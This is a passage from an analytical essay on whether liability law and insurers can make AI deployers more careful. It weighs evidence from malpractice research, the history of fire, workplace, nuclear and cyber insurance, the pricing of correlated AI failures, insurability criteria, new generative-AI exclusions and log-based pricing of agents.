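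Most studies have found no such effect. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 of them in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between liability risk and deaths, and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient satisfaction or counts of preventable injuries, five found a link in at least some of their analyses.

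Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reached a different conclusion in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). They compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2006 with hospitals in states that did not change their rules. They measured preventable injuries, such as instruments left inside a patient or infections from intravenous lines. These injuries became more common after the caps, rising gradually over several years. The increase included injuries that rarely lead to a lawsuit as well as those that often do, which suggests that hospitals had relaxed their general safety efforts.

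The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Most patients who die in hospital die of their illness, so a modest change in care may not show up in the death rate. A careful hospital has much more control over preventable injuries. Timing matters too, because a study that looks only at the first year or two after a cap on damages would miss a gradual decline in care. Some studies also measure the risk of liability by the number of claims or the price of insurance. Bad care can raise both, which would hide any benefit from the threat of lawsuits. Zabinski and Black avoid that problem by using changes in the law, but they study only five states, where something else may have changed at the same time.

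Doctors also bear little of the cost of their errors. Most have insurance, and their premiums usually depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Doctors' share of the cost is tiny by the standards of the optimistic argument, so its supporters should expect only a small effect on care. The malpractice studies are therefore better evidence about weak liability than about what would happen if a deployer paid the full cost of its errors.

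People may also respond to liability without becoming safer. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment but their family members could. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less intensive care, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide more care, which apparently did not help patients. A deployer might similarly add disclaimers and keep longer logs while its agent keeps making the same errors.

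### Experiments with something at stake

An experimenter can vary the stakes directly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to base it on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

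Participants held back when errors cost them money, as the third premise predicts, but the model they held back from would have earned them more. Its errors were frequent and visible, since no forecast of this kind is exactly right. With a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks, the bias described earlier pushes people toward delegating more, because they tend to underweight a rare failure they have never seen. The financial stake made people respond to the errors they noticed rather than to the true failure rate.

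In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave bad advice. They told some of the students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. No money depended on it, but students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions caught more of the aid's mistakes. Students who had to answer for something else, such as their speed, did not. The engineers in He and colleagues' study were in a similar position to those students, because their company had asked them to account for how much they merged.

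## Whether insurers have made other technologies safer

An insurer that covered the software company's bugs would lose money on each one, so it would care more about who reviewed the code than about how much of it the engineers merged. Some legal scholars therefore conclude that insurers can act as private regulators. If they are right, insurers could make a deployer more cautious when it misjudges the failure rate or when its managers are focused on something else.

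### The tools insurers have

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, is the best-known version of this view. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they argue that preventing accidents saves an insurer money, because it has already collected the premium and must pay for every covered loss. An insurer can also require a cheap precaution, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Insurers are also well informed, because they see the claims of all their policyholders, while a court sees only the disputes that reach it and a government agency often inspects only a small sample of what firms do.

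| Tool | How it could reduce harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premium | Careful policyholders pay less | Car owners who fit a tracker against theft often get 20% off |
| Deductible | The policyholder still pays the first part of each loss | Cyber insurers keep deductibles high |
| Required standard | The insurer covers only firms that take a precaution | Cyber insurers ask for a second proof of identity at login |
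| Inspection | The insurer finds hazards the policyholder missed | Engineers visit landfills and nuclear plants |
| Refusal | The riskiest firms get no cover, or lose it | An insurer cancels a policy after finding a false answer on the application |
| Safety research | Everyone learns of better precautions | Car insurers fund crash tests and lobbied for airbags |

An insurer can have a stronger incentive than its customers to put trackers in cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each tracker also protects other people's cars, and its buyer gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars in the area gets much more of it.

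Anat Lior extended the discussion to AI in 2021. Trout also cites her argument that insurance helps innovation and competition because small companies struggle to spread their risks themselves.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who study insurance law, doubt that insurers regulate nearly as well as this theory suggests. They argue that most of insurers' tools only limit the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for example, leaves part of the loss uninsured, so they count it as a lack of insurance rather than a form of regulation. They also point out that an insurer may pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a rival that offers the safer firm a lower premium. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior more than its size suggests, but he accepts that competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety.

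Insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law first makes them liable for those costs, according to comments the Institute for Law & AI published in 2025 on the draft report of California's working group on frontier AI models.

### When insurance does more good than harm

In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why the record is mixed. He says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's safety efforts outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. This is most likely when the policyholder had poor incentives to begin with, because an insurer can't improve on a firm that already takes the right amount of care.

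In the earlier monitoring example, $2,000 of monitoring cuts the chance of a $100,000 failure from 10% to 2%, so a deployer that pays for all the harm will buy the monitoring. If the deployer then takes out full insurance at a fixed premium, it has no financial reason to keep the monitoring, and the chance of failure rises to 10%. If the insurer requires the monitoring, the chance falls back to 2%, the same as without insurance.

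Now suppose the deployer thinks failures are ten times rarer than they are. It expects only $1,000 of harm a year, so it buys no monitoring, and the chance of failure is 10% even without insurance. The insurer's monitoring requirement would now reduce the expected harm from $10,000 to $2,000. But this deployer would probably refuse the policy, because it would pay $2,000 for monitoring and at least $2,000 in premiums to deal with a risk it estimates at $1,000. Trout makes the same point about overconfident firms in general, which is one reason he wants some insurance to be compulsory.

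He expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. Some evidence on pollution fits this. The studies he cites suggest that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes makes it worse and at best helps slightly, whereas insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to reduce harm. The evidence from car insurance is also mixed. One study found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. In another, safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in return for possible discounts, and then became 30% safer.

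How much insurers improve safety also depends on the type of insurer and policy. Insurers told Trout that they pay far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to small ones. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and he finds that mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, account for nearly all the prominent successes.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would gain if customers and legislators came to see AI insurance as a safety measure. He says the company did not fund the research and that he finished it before joining. He also wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist. None of this makes his model wrong, but he chose many of the precedents and often gives insurers a generous share of the credit.

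### Fire

Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, and fires became much more costly. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), fire insurers encouraged owners to build in brick, spread advice on preventing fires and improved firefighters' equipment. Trout and colleagues credit Benjamin Franklin with solving the city's fire crisis through market incentives rather than regulation. Later, when electricity brought new hazards, property insurers paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment.

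The insurers had a good reason to act, because a brick house also protects the houses next to it, and a company that insures the whole street gains from all of that protection. But brick stops fire from spreading whether or not insurers recommend it, and part of the improvement came from better equipment. Owners also had their own reason to be careful, since a fire could destroy their home and belongings, and insurance money doesn't replace everything. A deployer doesn't have this reason to be careful when the person its agent might harm is a stranger.

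Ben-Shahar and Logue report that the insurance industry developed many of the standards for fire prevention and for building codes, which builders, courts and lawmakers then accepted. They also note that state and local governments set building safety standards, typically by adopting a version of a model code. Insurers can refuse to cover a dangerous building, but they can't forbid anyone to build it, as a city can. The history of fire safety is therefore good evidence that insurers can find out which precautions work, but weaker evidence that they can get people to adopt them without the law.

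### Workplace injuries

In the 1910s American states began to make employers pay for injuries at work whether or not the employer had been careless. Employers had to buy insurance, and the insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945.

The law came first, and it would have made accidents more expensive for employers even without insurers visiting factories. Trout attributes the fall to better technology and safety practices. The period also includes the Depression and a world war, which changed who worked and what they made. The 50% fall therefore reflects the combined effect of the law, the insurers, new machinery and the economy.

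Better evidence of the insurers' own contribution comes from experience rating, which raises or lowers an employer's premium according to its past claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. Firm size probably matters because a company with ten workers may go years without a serious injury however careless it is, so the insurer can learn very little from its claims. Insurers would face the same difficulty with rare AI failures, even when the deployer is a large company.

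The law matters as much as the insurers to the optimistic argument. Legislators raised employers' share of the costs without requiring workers to prove fault, and made insurance compulsory. Insurers then had a clear liability to price and little to gain from arguing about blame. The rules for AI deployers are much less settled.

### Nuclear power

Electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who would be liable for an accident, made insurance compulsory and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what it finds. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and the industry's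 own safety index, so they seem to track real differences between plants.

A study published in 1981 inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. An official report of 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years on average, and the report's rate one every 200 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

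This is impressive, but it doesn't prove that insurers foresaw the risk. A premium covers uncertainty as well as the expected loss, so insurers who were simply unsure of the risk would also seem to have predicted frequent accidents. Trout dates their accurate pricing to the 1970s, but the study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, and some of the premiums may already have reflected it. The two estimates also differ by a factor of 50, not the two orders of magnitude he gives.

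An accurate premium doesn't by itself make a reactor safer. The Three Mile Island accident happened while American Nuclear Insurers was already covering the industry's liability. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but adds that nobody knows how many such accidents would have happened without the insurer.

The larger change came afterwards, when the operators realised that one company's carelessness could ruin them all and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums. Trout writes that critical safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers".

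The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also call on the state. It once got a plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke licences. Operators therefore had to answer to their insurer, their competitors and a regulator that could close them down. The insurers deserve some of the credit for incidents becoming rarer, but no one can tell from the record how much, because all three were putting pressure on operators at the time.

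### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. It grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those residents sued, and insurers began to offer cover for the legal costs. They later added cover for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money.

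In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would use their claims data to work out which security measures prevented attacks, then reward companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, faster than an agency could write a regulation.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers have helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability for them, but have done little to make those companies' systems more secure. Schwarcz also criticised the general theory with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy.

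Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks from the beginning. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The data insurers did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many companies' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a client was. Most relied on long questionnaires, which asked, for instance, whether the company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company could truthfully answer yes and still have left a few old accounts unprotected, which is enough to let an attacker in. A technical inspection would have found more, but inspections cost money and annoy clients, who can go to a less demanding insurer. So most insurers based premiums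 on a company's revenue and industry, and companies paid much the same however much they spent on security.

After a cyberattack, insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and anything the investigators write down may help people who sue the company. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) reports that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. The insurer saves money on that claim but loses information it needs to learn which safeguards work. Ben-Shahar and Logue expected insurers to learn about safety from claims, but in these cases the threat of liability prevents that.

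Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. Companies don't have to report most failures of chatbots and agents, and the victim of an attack may never learn that AI was involved. Few insurers employ people who can assess an AI model, and even experts disagree about which safeguards work. But Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may still be able to reliably model the risk of accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as self-driving car crashes.

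### Trout's reply

Trout answers that this describes how cyber insurers used to work. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host those systems, instead of using an annual questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

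This is a fair correction, and it shows that insurers can settle on a precaution that lasts. But neither Trout nor Riedenstein shows that breaches became rarer as a result, or that companies wouldn't have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway as attacks increased. A good test would compare companies whose insurers imposed the requirement early with similar companies whose insurers imposed it later.

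Trout also thinks insurers could learn about AI faster than they learned about nuclear power, because they can hire testers at low cost to attack an AI system and can't do the same with a reactor. That would help with faults testers can find, but a few thousand test attacks are weak evidence about a failure that happens once in a million tasks.

He also defends the industry's pricing. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects. Insurers generally aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, the year of two huge international cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because much of the NotPetya loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies.

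Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which pushed employees into hurried remote work and gave criminals new opportunities. He notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware from 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, and on either account insurers didn't anticipate the losses.

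A healthy loss ratio shows that premiums cover claims, which they can do even if every client is careless. Both sides agree that insurers can stay solvent by pricing on crude measures such as size and industry, but they disagree about whether premiums set this way improve safety.

Trout argues that insurers do make technologies safer, because a premium that ignores how careful a company is can still rise with how much the company does. Suppose two firms each delegate a million tasks a year, and each failure costs $10,000. The careful firm's agent fails once in 100,000 tasks and the careless firm's once in 20,000, so their expected costs are 10 cents and 50 cents per task. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both the average, 30 cents per task, before adding its own expenses. Both firms will stop delegating tasks that save them less than 30 cents. Neither can lower its premium by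 improving its agent, and the careful firm gives up some tasks that were worth delegating. But the careless firm delegates less than it would if it paid nothing for its errors.

This reply is useful because it addresses the amount of delegation, which negligence law tends to leave unrestrained. However, it works only if the premium rises with the number of delegated tasks, and a premium based on revenue and industry doesn't. Trout lists the scale of deployment among the measures insurers can use, but an AI insurer would have to write its policies to use it.

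### What both sides accept

Trout concedes the point about lawyers and agrees that insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company under attack, which reduces liability but makes further harm more likely. He thinks only policy can fix this, through disclosure rules and clearer liability. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, and point out that Congress didn't require companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks until 2022, 20 years after California's law on stolen data. Both sides welcome California's 2025 transparency law, which makes large AI developers report their risks and safeguards.

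Schwarcz and Wolff also agree with Trout that insurers, left to themselves, will try to avoid covering AI catastrophes rather than prevent them, but they disagree about what to do. Schwarcz and Wolff want rules that apply before any harm occurs, including audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same questions as insurers. Trout sees that as a reason to prefer insurance, because an insurer that gets the answer wrong loses its own money. He wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that insurers spend their effort on preventing harm rather than disputing who was careless.

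### An insurer owned by the AI companies

Trout's preferred remedy is for the leading AI developers to form a mutual, as the nuclear industry has done, that would insure them all against specified catastrophes. Each company would pay according to its activity and risk, and any surplus would go back to the members. Because each member would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to insist that they take care.

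He would back this with a law requiring the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. The policy couldn't exclude the catastrophes that the law named, and a company couldn't meet the requirement with its own captive insurer, which would be too close to the company to restrain it. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

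Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He expects commercial insurers to stop offering cover above $500 million, so he thinks a dedicated institution is necessary.

A mutual with so few members would spread losses poorly. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, a single full claim would use up two years of premiums. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for rare and enormous losses. He thinks the main benefit is that someone with money at stake would have to model the risks and inspect the companies.

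It is harder to predict whether rivals would inspect one another strictly. When nuclear operators joined forces, most sold electricity in their own regions and had little to fear from sharing their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from another company might learn valuable secrets. The members might also prefer low standards. Trout warns that where courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry may gain little from raising everyone's standards, which is another reason he favors liability without proof of fault.

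The nuclear industry's history suggests that the prospect of shared costs may not be enough to make companies police one another. In 1975 the law made each operator liable for part of the cost of a major accident at another operator's plant, payable only after the accident. Trout notes that the operators didn't form their mutual or police one another effectively until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had shown them what an accident would cost.

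## How insurers price or exclude AI risk

AI insurers have few claims and no accident like Three Mile Island to learn from when deciding what to charge or whether to offer cover at all.

### What goes into a premium

A premium has three main parts besides the insurer's running costs. The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. A margin for uncertainty protects the insurer in case it has underestimated that chance. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money the insurer keeps in reserve for a bad year.

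Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to firms that delegate work to AI agents, and each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects ten claims totaling $10 million. How much the actual total differs from $10 million depends on whether the claims share a cause.

If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the insurer's total payout is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million. If instead all 1,000 firms use the same model and a single defect causes every claim, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The standard deviation is then $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $100 million.

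The table assumes that the insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, and that its investors want 8% a year on their capital.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Cost of capital per policy | $720 | $79,200 |
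| Premium before running costs and margin | $10,720 | $89,200 |

When the same failure can affect insured firms at once, each firm pays a premium almost nine times the harm it expects to cause. Many firms would refuse the policy, including some that gain more from delegating to AI than the harm they expect to cause.

Real portfolios fall somewhere in between, and selling more policies doesn't remove the shared part of the risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this. If a shared failure has probability *q*, the variance of the average claim approaches

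*q*(1 − *q*) × (*S* − *I*)²

as the number of policies grows, where *S* is the expected claim per policy when the shared failure happens and *I* is the expected claim when it doesn't. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the shared failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting everyone, and each policy otherwise has a 0.9% chance of a claim. Shared failures then account for only a tenth of the expected claims, but the standard deviation for 1,000 policies is about $31 million, ten times the independent figure.

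Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to a figure cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). But firms that share a model don't necessarily share its losses. As Xu and colleagues point out, the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. A model that misreads bereavement fares would cause losses for airlines and hardly anyone else. The risk of shared losses is greatest for failures that don't depend on the task, such as a faulty update or a security hole.

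Insurers are also likely to add a large margin for uncertainty. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't properly evaluate the newest models and have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

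| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that follow a predictable pattern | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | An amount the insurer can afford | Faulty code could disrupt many firms at once |
| Average loss | A moderate amount | Fines and damage to reputation can be large |
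| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far, though enough losses are likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage their AI |
| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover losses and stay affordable | Uncertainty could price out small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
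| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Settled law | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

In a shorter summary, the Geneva Association (2025) names maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. It describes its ratings as subjective and meant for discussion. CSIS names the same three problems in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another.

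The huge size of possible losses and the lack of a typical loss are each less of an obstacle to insuring AI than they look. An insurer can cap what it pays on each policy, so a huge possible loss is mainly a problem when many policies pay out together. CSIS illustrates the lack of a typical loss with cases that run from Air Canada's 812-dollar fare refund to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer would price these as separate risks, as property insurers do with kitchen fires and refinery explosions.

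Information asymmetry is harder to deal with, because an insurer that caps its payments may still not know whether a customer's agent can delete a database. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which CSIS quotes, found that insurers collect little data on AI use when they write policies. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

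The Geneva Association finds that older, narrower AI fits the criteria for insurability fairly well. A system that only sorts mortgage applications makes a limited range of errors, which an insurer can define and count. This suggests that insurers could price many kinds of delegation long before they could price a general-purpose agent.

In May 2026 the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham, who is sceptical of insurers as regulators, and Catherine Sharkey wrote that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk.

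### Permission to exclude and exclusions in force

Most existing policies don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This weakens the argument that insurance helps keep AI delegation in step with reliability. If a firm lets an AI agent handle refunds and its liability premium stays the same, the insurer bears much of the new risk and the firm has less reason to be careful.

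In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, called exclusions, that remove claims related to generative AI from a policy. The broadest one for general liability policies removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

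If the agent in the earlier heating example ran on a generative model, this clause could let the property company's insurer refuse to cover the shopkeeper's $400,000 claim. The property company would still owe whatever a court awarded.

Some insurers have written their own, wider exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, as quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CSIS warns that a lawyer could leave the defendant without cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. Injured people who want the insurer to pay would then have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints, which would make AI failures even harder to count.

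Figures on how many insurers are allowed to use AI exclusions are much easier to find than figures on how many use them. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, citing an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, but CSIS reports that it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion.

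Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, and classed 2,369 of them as in force (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). One form filed in 50 jurisdictions can create 50 records, so about 82 nationwide filings would produce the whole total. The count also doesn't measure how many policies carry an exclusion, because a form can be in force in a state before the insurer has attached it to any policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the same 2,369 simply as exclusions that insurers had filed, and refers to the "limited rollout of AI exclusions to date".

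More recent reports suggest that exclusions are reaching customers. In November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them as spreading through general and professional liability policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh represents the buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. Its campaign suggests that the threat of exclusions is real, but doesn't show how many policies have changed at renewal.

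CSIS also presents a table of AI risks and types of policy as evidence that insurers are retreating. In the table, 90 of the 112 cells show no cover, but most of them are empty because each type of policy normally covers only certain risks. Employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall. The Geneva Association adapted the table from Aon's 2023 work, which predates ISO's exclusions.

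ISO is also now considering exclusions for agents. These could matter more for delegation, since an agent can cause a loss by acting rather than by producing text.

### What the new policies cover

A few insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and some of them test the system first. Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018. Its experts examine the system and base the price on its error rate. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse.

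Suppose a lender uses AI to screen 10,000 mortgage applications, with an agreed error rate of 2%, and its policy pays $5,000 for each error above that rate. If the system makes 300 errors, 100 more than agreed, the lender receives $500,000. The lender no longer has to rely on the developer's claim about the error rate, because an insurer has tested the system and would lose money if its own estimate were too low. For frequent errors that are easy to count, this is close to the mechanism the optimistic argument depends on.

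The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, insures only customers certified as meeting its safety standard for agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. Armilla, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis, covers AI that performs worse than expected, including by making up answers. Testudo pays for lawsuits over a firm's use of generative AI. In June 2026, CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its existing types of insurance, which removes doubt about whether a claim qualifies but does not in itself require testing.

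These policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A clause that names one model could leave a firm without cover after the developer updates it, when the firm's record of clean tasks has also lost much of its value. An addition that AXA XL launched for its cyber policies in 2024 covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but generally not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS points out that this excludes the customers most likely to need the cover.

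Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at the company supplying the model. This makes sense for the insurer, since one such failure could affect many policyholders at once and bankrupt it. But a firm that buys such a policy would have no cover for that failure.

Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. CSIS calls the market "boutique", and these limits are tiny compared with the claims large developers face, but they are ample for most deployers' errors. A $25 million policy would cover the flooded shop more than 60 times over. For an ordinary deployer, the policy's exclusions probably matter more than its limit.

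Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to start selling a policy on January 1, 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. It would cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, and losses such as misdirected transactions (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

### Pricing agents from tests and logs

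Insurers usually start with limited cover and expand it as claims come in. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so old claims soon stop predicting new ones. They want insurers to use test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. Their report has more than 30 authors, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse everything in it. Trout's employer has a commercial interest in the issue.

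Test scores can support a price for common errors but, like any short record, they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

Xu and colleagues propose pricing agents from the logs of what they do at work. Their method scores each action for how far its damage could spread and how uncertain it is, among other things, then multiplies the result by how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file therefore adds nothing to the score, but deleting a database can add a lot. The method combines the score with information about the customer to estimate the expected claim:

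*p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × the expected value of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, *S* is its size, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the policy's limit. The customer pays a fraction *r* of the loss above the deductible, and the multiplier *v* is lower when the log doesn't clearly link the loss to the agent. Suppose a database job has a 1% chance of doing $500,000 of damage, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. If the customer pays 10% of the loss above the deductible and *v* is 0.8, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $450,000, or $3,240.

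Such a premium would rise with every risky task a firm delegated, so it would restrain the amount of delegation too.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with about $17,700 for charging every user of a product the same price. But the simulated losses came from the paper's own scoring rules, so the low error largely shows that the method can reproduce its own assumptions. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels from the paper, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right.

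The score did less well on real coding sessions, where it ranked a session that went wrong above one that didn't about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues also used it to decide which of 1,000 sessions a person should review. They estimated that this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. That would be valuable because it prevents losses rather than just paying for them.

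Nobody has yet checked these prices against settled insurance claims. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as a comparison of methods rather than as rates an insurer could charge. They also limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions. In their simulation, better pricing alone did not keep the insurer solvent. Adding a large charge for the worst losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to about 80%, but fewer customers bought the policy.

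Independent inspectors could also give insurers better information. Connecticut plans to license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot that starts in July 2027. Firms that pass will be able to use the result as evidence if someone sues them. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified firm isn't liable, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of, for example, intentional misconduct. That might make the firm easier to insure, but the firm would also pay less of the cost of any harm, which could weaken its reason to be careful. CSIS supports licensing such inspectors, and discloses that Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored its research.

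### What happens when insurers withdraw

CSIS expects AI exclusions to slow adoption, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. The effect probably depends on how much a firm has to lose and whether it knows about the exclusion.

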